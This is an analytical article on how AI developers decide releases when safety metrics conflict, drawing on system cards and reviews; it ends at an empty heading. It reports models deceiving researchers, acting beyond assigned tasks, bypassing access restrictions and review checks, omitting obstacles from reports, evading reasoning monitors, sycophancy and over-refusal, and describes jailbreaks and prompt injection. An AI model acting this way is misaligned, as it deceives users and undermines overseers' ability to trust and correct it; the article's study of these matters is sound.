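# How release decisions should weigh safety metrics that move in opposite directions

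## What it means for safety metrics to conflict

AI developers test each new language model for harmful behaviour before they release it, and compare the results with those of the model it would replace. The results are often mixed. For example, the new model may resist one kind of attack better than the old one but handle another kind of dangerous conversation worse. The developer must then decide whether to release it. They can reject any model that does worse on the most important tests, set a limit for each risk, rank the risks by importance, or combine all the results into one weighted score. These rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same results.

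### The release decision

The simplest release decision involves an *incumbent* model, which is already deployed, and a *candidate* model, which would replace it. The developer can release the candidate, or hold it back and keep the incumbent running. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, build a release procedure on this choice, in which users keep the unchanged incumbent if the evidence for the candidate is insufficient. Holding still allows harm, because the incumbent's own failures continue for as long as the candidate is held back.

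The evidence consists of *safety metrics*, each a measured rate or score for one kind of harmful or undesired behaviour, such as the share of attacks that succeed. Developers publish them at release in a system card or model card. A *regression* on a metric means the candidate does worse than the incumbent.

Suppose a developer has the four results below. The numbers are invented. All of them are failure rates, so lower is better.

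| Metric | Incumbent | Candidate | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related jailbreaks that succeed | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 |
| Prompt injections that succeed | 4.0% | 1.5% | −2.5 |
| False reports by the model of its own actions | 1.0% | 1.6% | +0.6 |
| Self-harm policy violations | 0.5% | 0.8% | +0.3 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse, so that the model helps with something harmful. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override the ones the model ought to follow. Typically, an attacker has hidden it in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this kind "indirect" and calls it "direct" when the user makes the attempt. As an example of the danger, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft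 365 Copilot through which a specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The third row covers cases like a model telling its user that it ran a check it never ran. The fourth covers replies that break the developer's policy on conversations about suicide and self-injury.

Suppose also that the developer gave both models the same test items, the same number of attempts and an equally reliable grader. Without these, comparing the models on even a single row means little. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated grader correctly grades 80% of each system's answers. But the grader wrongly passes more of one system's answers and wrongly fails more of the other's. The measured attack success rates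 average 46% and 60%, so one system looks much safer even though both are equally vulnerable.

### Dominance

Two options are easy to compare when one *dominates* the other. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition: one option dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and strictly better on at least one. If the candidate's last two rows had stayed at 1.0% and 0.5%, it would dominate the incumbent. We could then compare them without deciding how much a jailbreak matters relative to a false report, because any weighting of the four rows that counts a failure as bad would rank the candidate at least as high as the incumbent.

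This is why analysts look for dominance first. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a Government Analysis Function handbook focused mainly on public-sector decisions in Britain, places this check before any discussion of weights and advises stopping the analysis if only one option remains. In its worked example, two options are dominated on every listed criterion, but the guide cautions that dropping them would be premature because cost is not listed and they might be cheap.

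The same caution applies to AI models, because a model that dominates another on one list of metrics may no longer do so when a metric is added. On its tests of challenging harmful requests, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra at least as safe as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra's *monitorability* had declined, meaning that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning was less able to catch misbehaviour. Adding monitorability to the list turns what looks like an easy case into a hard one.

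In the invented example neither model dominates, and the two are incomparable rather than tied. If they were equally safe overall, any small improvement to the candidate would make it the safer model. But if the candidate's prompt injection rate fell from 1.5% to 1.4%, neither model would dominate, because the two regressions would remain. Ranking the models requires a judgement about how the metrics trade off. Comparing averages involves such a judgement, but leaves it unstated. The candidate's average failure rate is about 1.2%, against 1.9% for the incumbent, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, an average can improve while any one of its components gets worse.

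Conflicts also become more likely as developers add tests. Suppose that the candidate and the incumbent are equally likely to score better on each of *m* metrics, that the metrics are independent and that ties are too rare to matter. Each model then has a 1/2^*m* chance of scoring better on all of them. The chance that one dominates the other is therefore 1/2^(*m*−1), the formula that Allmendinger and colleagues give. That is one in two for two metrics, one in eight for four and one in 512 for ten.

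For some behaviours, a new model is almost as likely to get worse as to improve, even though developers are trying to improve it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five successors and rose in four. Even a candidate with a 90% chance of improving on each of 20 independent metrics has only about a 12% chance of improving on all of them.

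Independence is the weaker assumption. Dominance is more common than the formula implies if metrics rise and fall together, and rarer if they move in opposite directions. Qi and colleagues describe an example of the second case in AI agents, where better memory makes an agent more effective but may put more private data at risk. Recent releases show some of both. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots for nine behaviours that can encourage unhealthy attachment, and compares four models released in September 2026 with earlier models from the same companies. All four had cut back on artificially human-sounding speech, by 9.9 to 34.8 percentage points, but only two had improved at disclosing that they were AI when a user seemed to take them for a person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a violation rate on disclosure 16.3 points higher than its predecessor's, although it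 broke slightly fewer requirements overall.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When people argue about a mixed result, they tend to switch between three questions that can have different answers: whether the candidate is safer than the incumbent, whether it is safe enough, and whether releasing it is better than the alternatives.

Testing whether a candidate is safer than the incumbent does not show how safe the incumbent is. The incumbent automatically passes the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, because the difference between a model and itself is zero. This is true even if the incumbent is very unsafe, and an equally unsafe candidate would also be eligible for release.

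Whether the candidate is safe enough depends on an absolute standard, not on how it compares with the incumbent. A 1.0% success rate for weapons-related jailbreaks may be far too high even if it is half the old rate, and a 0.8% rate of self-harm violations may be tolerable even if it is worse than before. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI shifts from comparing two models to judging whether the new one is safe enough. From simulated conversations, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of the model's replies, while disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged the increase acceptable because the absolute rate remained low and the model met its safety bar. That is a reasonable argument that the new model is safe enough, but it doesn't establish that it is safer than the old one.

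Whether to release a model also depends on the alternatives. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats acceptable risk as a choice between options, in which people accept an option along with its risks and benefits, and what they should accept depends on what else they could have. Suppose the developer's ceiling for weapons-related jailbreaks is 0.5%. The candidate, at 1.0%, isn't safe enough. But the incumbent is at 2.0%, so holding the candidate back keeps the worse model in use, at least on that metric. If those were the only two choices, the ceiling would be an odd reason to hold the candidate back, but there are usually others. The developer might retrain the candidate, put a filter in front of it, restrict who can use it, or withdraw the incumbent as well. How useful the candidate is also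 matters, and none of the four safety metrics measures that.

### Why percentage points do not add up

Adding up the four changes in the example doesn't produce a meaningful total, because a point on one test is a different quantity from a point on another. The absolute changes add up to an improvement of 2.6 percentage points, which would favor releasing the candidate. In relative terms, jailbreaks fall by 50% and prompt injections by 62.5%, while false reports and self-harm violations each rise by 60%. Those changes add up to a net worsening of 7.5%, which would favor holding it.

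Tests differ in difficulty, and the people who write them choose how hard they are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two harassment figures for the same model. On deliberately hard prompts, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, about 18% of the answers failed. On a sample resembling ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies might violate the harassment policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, so a one-point change on the first test is not equivalent to a one-point change on the second.

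Whether a new model looks safer than an older one can depend on the choice of prompts. Huang and colleagues took some of their prompts directly from real conversations and had AI models rewrite others to make violations show up more readily. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower violation rate than Claude Opus 4.7 on the rewritten prompts (26.5% against 30.1%) but a higher rate on the real ones (33.5% against 31.9%).

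The number of attempts matters as much as the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a jailbreaking study that counted an attack as successful if any one of 392 sampled answers was harmful. Under that rule, a prompt that works 1% of the time on a single try succeeds about 98% of the time. In the weapons row, the candidate halves the single-try rate from 2.0% to 1.0%. If we make the simplifying assumption that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the success rate for someone willing to try 392 times falls only from 99.96% to about 98%.

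Situations also differ in how often they arise. If users raised self-harm a thousand times as often as anyone attempted a weapons-related jailbreak, the 0.3-point regression would add 300 failures for every one that the 1.0-point improvement removed. Test scores don't measure this ratio. Developers can estimate it from usage data, but the estimates depend on the method used. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its earlier figure for GPT-5.5 works out to 56 per 100,000. OpenAI changed its estimation method in between and considers the two sets of estimates not comparable, so the lower figure can't be read as an improvement.

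Failures differ in severity as well. One successful answer about weapons could contribute to many deaths, and 300 bad replies about self-harm could include several that each lead to a death. A false report may waste an afternoon or conceal a deleted database. Frequency and severity together could be used to convert each metric into expected harm, a common unit. But somebody has to estimate both, and the estimates are very rough for rare catastrophes.

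### What makes a decision rule defensible

Without a common unit for the metrics, a developer can't show that its decision was the correct one, but it can still decide by a defensible rule. A rule is defensible here if the developer can give reasons for it in advance, it gives consistent results across cases, and the developer can apply it with the evidence it will have.

Developers have to give their reasons in advance because the example can be used to justify almost any decision afterwards. Someone who wants to release the new model can correctly point to the halved jailbreak rate, and someone who wants to hold it back can correctly point to the 60% rise in self-harm violations. A reason is more convincing if the developer committed to it before knowing which model it would favour.

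Consistency means that similar cases get similar verdicts and that verdicts don't depend on irrelevant details. The rule "release if more metrics improve than regress" can fail this requirement. In the example, two metrics improve and two regress. If the weapons test were split into a chemical part and a biological part, and both improved, the count would become three to two and the candidate would be released, even though neither model had changed.

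If the developer had tested each model on 1,000 conversations about self-harm, the rates of 0.5% and 0.8% would mean five and eight failures, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. A rule that depends on whether self-harm violations really went up needs either far more conversations or an instruction for what to do when the developer can't tell.

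## How AI developers have reported and decided on mixed results

Real releases produce conflicts like the one in the invented example, and developers have settled them in different ways. OpenAI settled two within two weeks in autumn 2026. In late September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable version of its flagship model, because of how the model behaved in internal tests. In early October it released GPT-6 Luna to free ChatGPT users, even though Luna did much worse than the model it replaced on a test for users under 18.

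### One model withheld, another released

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model would have been a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help, but in internal testing it didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (September 28) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had chosen not to release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

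The gain and the loss may well have had the same cause. A model that persists with a hard task will run into more failed steps and missing permissions than one that gives up early. One way to finish the task is to go ahead without permission, which the model may then leave out of its report. If so, OpenAI could not simply have kept the persistence and removed the unauthorized actions and incomplete reports.

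Holding the model back also had fairly minor downsides, because the existing model, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old and customers could keep using it.

Luna is the GPT-6 model for free ChatGPT users, and Sol is the version for paying users. OpenAI published the card for both models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on October 7. Luna began replacing GPT-5.6 Luna for free users the next day. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, a Chinese news article on the release, gives many of the card's figures.

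Several results were good. At every effort level tested, both GPT-6 models were better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps adjusting the wording in response to the model's replies. Luna followed the system's instructions 99.79% of the time when a user tried to override them. The two GPT-5.6 models each exploited a configuration flaw to escape an automatic review of their coding work in 0.3% of cases, while the GPT-6 models never did. Each GPT-6 model also beat its GPT-5.6 counterpart on nearly all measures of factual accuracy.

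OpenAI also tested whether the models would find a way around access restrictions. Luna did so in 15.9% of cases and Sol in 28%, both less often than the GPT-5.6 models. But OpenAI warned that the models increasingly recognised that they were being tested, and often used this to justify prohibited actions. Most often, they mistook the exercise for a prompt-injection test, treated an ordinary restriction as an attacker's instruction and bypassed it. OpenAI therefore left open how well the results reflect real behaviour.

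GPT-6's declines were on tests of sensitive content, including self-harm, gore and sexual content. On a test of whether a model encourages emotional dependence in users under 18, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, compared with 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's content scores normally give the share of replies that contain nothing disallowed. If this one does too, the failure rate more than tripled, from 7.3% to 26.6%.

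Chance is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Even if OpenAI had used only 100 independent conversations per model, the drop would be nearly four times its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower than 26.6%, because OpenAI builds many of its content tests from difficult conversations, but the same is true of the old model's 7.3%.

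Not every GPT-6 model had this problem. In September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra applied age-appropriate limits for users under 18 more consistently than before. This shows that moving to the new generation didn't by itself require weaker protection for teenagers. Astra is more capable than Luna, though, so OpenAI may not have been able to get the same result from Luna.

It is hard to tell what rule led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but release Luna. OpenAI may consider deception and unauthorised action by a capable agent more serious than emotional dependence on a chatbot. It may instead have a limit for each, which only GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded. Or it may have decided that the improvement over a three-week-old model wasn't worth the trouble, whereas free users had more to gain from an upgrade. These explanations imply different decisions in later cases, including that of the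 next Astra model.

### What OpenAI accepted in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which covers what a model tells its user when something stops it from completing a task. This is similar to one of the behaviours that had counted against GPT-6.1.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the results that OpenAI chose to highlight. On most alignment tests, which look for behaviour that the developer and user wouldn't want, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tests that resemble long pieces of work. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on that work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was probably being tested (evaluation awareness), and in some tests it was better at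 evading a monitor that reads its reasoning.

OpenAI released a model that was worse than its predecessor at not leaving obstacles out of its reports. Leaving out an obstacle is milder than an outright lie, but it can still do harm. For example, an agent might report that it has moved a company's records to a new database without mentioning that one file wouldn't open. Every statement in the report could be true, but the user would still delete the old copy.

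That rules out explaining the September decision by a strict rule that no model may report on its work less honestly than the one before, because OpenAI would then have had to withhold GPT-6.2 too. OpenAI may instead tolerate some worsening, have a fixed limit that GPT-6.2 met and GPT-6.1 didn't, let gains elsewhere make up for the worsening, or count omissions separately from lies. Telling these apart would require GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests.

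Mowshowitz is unimpressed by the finding that most alignment scores were similar. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". He also expects tests to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows, so he takes similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. Others may not share his judgement of Astra. His argument about similar scores is stronger, because the same card reports more evaluation awareness, and a steady score is weaker evidence of alignment if the model has become better at recognising tests.

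GPT-6.2 had also become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses, and Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated. Unlike with the other regressions, OpenAI changed the release candidate instead of only deciding whether to accept it.

An outside tester prompted a similar repair. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an agent is asked to get around the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and also runs separate classifiers that block them whatever the model does. With the classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested refused 2.1%. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept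 helping, which is less useful to an attacker but still reveals a method.

SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, and the new version refused every request when the classifiers were off.

Throughout this period, every version with the full set of production safeguards refused all the requests. Someone who tested only the finished product would have found no regression. Whether a safety metric gets worse can therefore depend on which layer the developer measures.

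### Choosing the model to compare with

The choice of which earlier model to compare against also matters. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant and a slower model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares Instant with two earlier models, the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant and the October 3 update that replaced it as ChatGPT's default. OpenAI had described that update in a separate addendum on sensitive conversations.

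GPT-5.1 Instant scored better than the August version on every test of difficult conversations. Against the October version, it did slightly worse on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. The October version was the one being replaced, so comparing against it shows what the release would change. The August comparison shows a longer trend, but it can't show that users would be at least as safe after the upgrade as before.

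OpenAI also had two kinds of evidence. Its offline tests used difficult conversations, typically very long ones that already contained bad replies from earlier models. Its live measurements came from A/B tests, which gave some users the new model and others the old one. The two sometimes differed on the most sensitive subjects.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant against October version | GPT-5.1 Thinking against GPT-5 Thinking |
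|---|---|---|
| Mental health, difficult conversations | Slightly worse | Better |
| Mental health, live use | Slightly better, low confidence | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, difficult conversations | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| Emotional reliance, live use | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide, live use | No clear change, low confidence | Better, low confidence |

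On emotional reliance, the Thinking model did slightly worse in the offline test of difficult conversations and better in live use, with high statistical confidence in the live result. Both results could be true, because a model can handle ordinary conversations better and still do worse with a user who has already spent hours in an unhealthy one. If most of the harm happens to those few users, the offline test is the better guide, even though it represents a tiny share of conversations.

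GPT-5.1 Thinking also had what OpenAI called light regressions on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and a regression on self-harm prompts that included images. OpenAI released the model and wrote that it was working on improvements in all these areas.

The GPT-6 results in October 2026 had the same ambiguity. The models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but 华尔街见闻 notes that their estimated scores were slightly lower than those of the September versions of GPT-6, with largely overlapping margins of error. Even a model's name may not identify the baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, because ChatGPT's ordinary chat moved to the August versions while its coding and work tools stayed on the July ones. A candidate could therefore perform better than one version and worse than the other.

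### Google's tables of changes

Google's model cards for Gemini present safety results as changes from an earlier model, which in principle makes regressions easy to find. In its 2025 card for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google reported that the model did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on safety in text conversations and 9.6% worse on safety with images. Google attributed part of this to false positives, meaning acceptable replies that the automatic grader had marked as violations. The new model also followed instructions more faithfully, and Google acknowledged that it sometimes produced violating content when a user explicitly asked for it.

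The changes in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) are far smaller. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, text safety changed by 0.10 percentage points, multilingual safety by 0.11, and image safety by 0.33 in the opposite direction. Google calls the first two changes "non-egregious", which suggests that those scores got worse and image safety improved. The company concludes that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms Gemini 3 Pro overall on safety and tone.

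Google doesn't explain how it reached its "overall" assessment. Adding the three safety changes gives a net improvement of 0.12 points, which would fit that assessment, but points on different tests aren't equivalent.

The changes may also be too small to distinguish from chance. If about 1% of replies violated the policy, each model would have to answer roughly 80,000 independent prompts for a rise of 0.1 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Giving both models the same prompts could reduce that number. The card gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error. It also omits the violation rates, so readers can't tell whether a rise of 0.1 points is a small fraction of the old rate or doubles it.

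Google says that it expects its automated results to vary and that staff therefore review the flagged replies. They found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious, but Google doesn't say how many were of each kind. If nearly all the flagged replies were false positives, the regression may not have been real, whereas if nearly all were minor violations, it was real but not very serious.

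For child safety, Google did have thresholds that a model must meet before launch. Expert teams set them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met them. These thresholds are the closest thing to a decision rule in the card's section on content safety, although the section doesn't include them.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. The following month OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

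Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good, and users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that specifically tracked sycophancy, so none of its metrics reflected their concern. It released the model on the basis of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

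Nobody was measuring sycophancy, so it could increase without any safety metric getting worse. The favourable A/B test results were also misleading, because people tend to like being agreed with and a more sycophantic model is therefore likely to win their approval. OpenAI let user approval outweigh the testers' concern, even though that approval was probably partly a symptom of the problem.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

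OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add sycophancy to its launch tests. The first change matters most here because good A/B results can no longer outweigh a serious concern about behaviour. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits this rule, but the decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra shows that not every increase in misleading reports blocks a launch.

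### The reasons developers give

Developers have mostly defended unfavourable results with one of five reasons. Each needs different evidence.

| Reason | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is noise | Live measurements of GPT-5.1 | A margin of error small enough to exclude a harmful increase |
| The grader made mistakes | Flagged replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same human review of both models, including replies that the grader passed |
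| The rate is still low | Forecast rise in sexual content for GPT-5.6 Sol | An estimate from real use and a limit chosen beforehand |
| Other safeguards will catch the failures | Dangerous capabilities of GPT-6.2 Astra | A test of those safeguards on the failures in question |
| A fix will follow | Self-harm prompts with images for GPT-5.1 Thinking | A deadline and a test that the fix must pass |

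Developers who cite noise or grader error as reasons to doubt a regression should be as ready to doubt an improvement for the same reasons. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.1 by attaching the same warning about low confidence to an apparent improvement on mental health and an apparent regression on emotional reliance. Google reported the outcome of its manual review only for the regressions. If the grader makes enough mistakes to account for two regressions of about 0.1 points, its mistakes may also account for an improvement of 0.33.

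Another problem with the appeal to noise is that a small test will usually fail to find a clear regression even when one exists, so a developer who treats "no clear regression" as good news benefits from testing less. OpenAI did say that it would continue its live measurements after launching GPT-5.1, to get a more precise answer and decide whether to add protections. But by then the users being measured are already talking to the new model.

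Developers who defend a release by pointing to a low rate of bad replies accept that the model got worse. This defense is strongest when the rate describes ordinary use, as in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol of 200 more replies with disallowed sexual content per million. One can at least argue about whether that increase is acceptable, but not from a score on a test of difficult conversations, which doesn't measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

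Google's "not egregious" is a variant of this reason, based on severity instead of frequency. Severity is a valid consideration, and for many harms it matters more than frequency, but readers can't check the claim without knowing what Google counts as egregious.

Developers who justify a release by pointing to other safeguards also accept that the model itself is risky. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. SecureBio found that the classifiers blocked every request, even when the model refused almost none. But it points out that an attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and that OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. If an attacker could get 1% of requests past the classifiers, a model that refuses everything would still stop all of them,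 while a model that refuses 2.1% would help with nearly all of them.

Safeguards can also fail in ways that a test of the model would not reveal. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on October 7, 2026, covers the teen protections OpenAI introduced that August. The testers used more than 4,000 prompts, before and after the launch. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay. But the testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts. Some protections got worse with the new teen mode.

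The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. It ran its tests before Luna reached free users, so the results aren't evidence about Luna. But they weaken any argument that a regression like Luna's is tolerable because the rest of the product will protect teenagers.

A promise to fix the problem later is the weakest of the five reasons, because it doesn't make the released model any safer. OpenAI wrote that it was "working on further improvements" to GPT-5.1 Thinking's handling of self-harm prompts with images, but gave no date or target. By contrast, OpenAI fixed GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals on DNA screening before release, and SecureBio could check the result. A promise made at launch is worth more if the developer can quickly return to the old model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but somebody still has to notice the harm first.

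None of these five reasons relies on compensation, where a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another. A developer could argue, for instance, that better resistance to jailbreaks justified a slightly worse record on emotional reliance. Compensation may often be the real reason for a release, and Google comes closest to saying so when it calls Gemini 3.1 Pro better overall. By explaining away each loss separately, a developer avoids having to say how much of one harm is worth accepting to reduce another.

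### What the cards leave out

The most important omission is the rule the developer used to combine the results. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI lists improvements and regressions, describes performance as comparable to the previous models and promises further work. It doesn't say how large a regression would have stopped the release, whether a regression on self-harm counts for more than one on harassment, or whether improvements elsewhere affected the decision. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card omits the same information. Developers' written frameworks set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but regressions like these mostly fall outside them.

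Without the rule, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it treats similar cases alike. If the next GPT model does slightly worse on mental health and OpenAI holds it back, the reason could be that OpenAI has become stricter, that the regression was larger than GPT-5.1's, or that the model offered fewer benefits. All three explanations would be consistent with what OpenAI published about GPT-5.1.

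The cards also contain little about alternatives. Luna's predecessor was already running and could have stayed in place for users under 18 while everyone else got the new model. OpenAI had the technical means to do something like this, since the GPT-5.1 card mentions sending sensitive conversations to specific safer models. To judge whether a release was reasonable, readers need to know which of these options the developer considered and what disadvantages each would have had.

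Developers sometimes qualify their safety results only after release. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. Six days later, it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests and warned that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified which of the tests it had built after training. It is good that OpenAI keeps a public log of these changes, but anyone who relied on the original card had less complete information for judging the release decision.

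System cards normally accompany releases, so they describe models that passed, which makes it very hard to infer a developer's standards from them. If every published model had a self-harm failure rate below 2%, the limit might be 2%, or it might be 10% and no candidate had yet come near it. Results for rejected models and for earlier versions of released models would help to locate the limit. SecureBio's account of the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant is valuable because it gives both the 2.1% score that led to a repair and the 100% score afterward. Equivalent figures for GPT-6.1 Astra would show more about how OpenAI weighs honesty against capability than another card for a model that passed.

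## When one metric changes what another one means

Even with complete results, including those for rejected models, a developer would have to work out which metrics measure separate benefits before applying a decision rule. A rule that counts, ranks or adds metrics normally treats each one as a separate benefit, but some aren't. Harmful answers may have become rarer only because the model now refuses more of everything. Improvements on four jailbreak tests may be a single improvement counted four times. A model that has become better at recognising tests may score better on many of them without being any safer.

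### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A model that refused every request would never help a criminal, but it would be useless. Developers therefore measure two kinds of error: answering requests that the model should refuse, and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). In a simplified picture, the model judges how suspicious each request looks and refuses those above some threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the model refuses more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The first error rate falls and the second rises, but the model hasn't become any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

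The developer can check this by comparing the candidate's scores with what the incumbent would have scored at a different threshold. Here are invented results for an incumbent and three possible candidates.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 10% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Candidate A | 5% | 18% | 2.56 |
| Candidate B | 5% | 14% | 2.73 |
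| Candidate C | 5% | 25% | 2.32 |

The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well each model separates harmful from harmless requests. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion scores of the two kinds of request, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Each error rate is converted into the number of standard deviations from the centre beyond which that share of a bell curve lies, and d′ is the sum of the two numbers. The incumbent's error rates are both 10%, which converts to 1.28, so its d′ is 2.56. Candidate A's rates of 5% and 18% convert to 1.64 and 0.92, which also add up to 2.56.

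All three candidates halve the rate of harmful answers but refuse more harmless requests, so none beats the incumbent on both metrics, though the candidates are very different models. Candidate A is the incumbent with a lower threshold. If the developer prefers that balance, it can lower the incumbent's threshold, so the lower rate of harmful answers is no reason to release A. Candidate C is worse than the incumbent, which could match C's 5% rate of harmful answers while refusing only 18% of harmless requests.

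Candidate B is better than the incumbent, even though it refuses more harmless requests. If the developer raised B's threshold until it refused 10% of harmless requests, like the incumbent, it would answer about 7.4% of harmful ones, which is fewer than the incumbent answers. A rule that rejected B for its over-refusal would exclude a better model because of a setting the developer could change.

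The bell curves are only an approximation, and real models don't have a single setting for caution. A separate filter usually has an adjustable threshold, so the developer can measure its error rates at many thresholds. For the model itself, the developer can vary the instructions about caution or train several versions.

The comparison also needs harmless requests that look a bit like harmful ones. A model that answers every question about cake recipes may still refuse a nurse who asks about a lethal dose. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests models on harmful and harmless requests of the same harm type. The index gives more weight to the refusal rate on harmful requests, but it also counts the compliance rate on harmless ones, so a model can't get the highest score by refusing everything.

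A combined score of this kind can still rise just because the threshold changed. If refusals counted double in an ordinary average, the incumbent in the table would score 90.0 and candidate A 90.7, although A is no better at separating the requests. The two rates are therefore worth publishing alongside the index.

Claude Opus 5.5 may be a real example of a changed threshold for refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. A higher threshold would produce this pattern, but so could a higher threshold combined with worse judgement. The rankings fit both explanations, but the actual rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the model it is being compared with could distinguish them.

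Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. It temporarily gave its cybersecurity safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false positives. This makes the filters refuse more requests, even though the model itself seems to refuse fewer than before.

Similar trade-offs exist outside refusals. A model can become less sycophantic simply by being more negative with everyone. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This pattern looks more like candidate B than candidate A, but confirming that would again require the rates.

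### Several tests of the same trait

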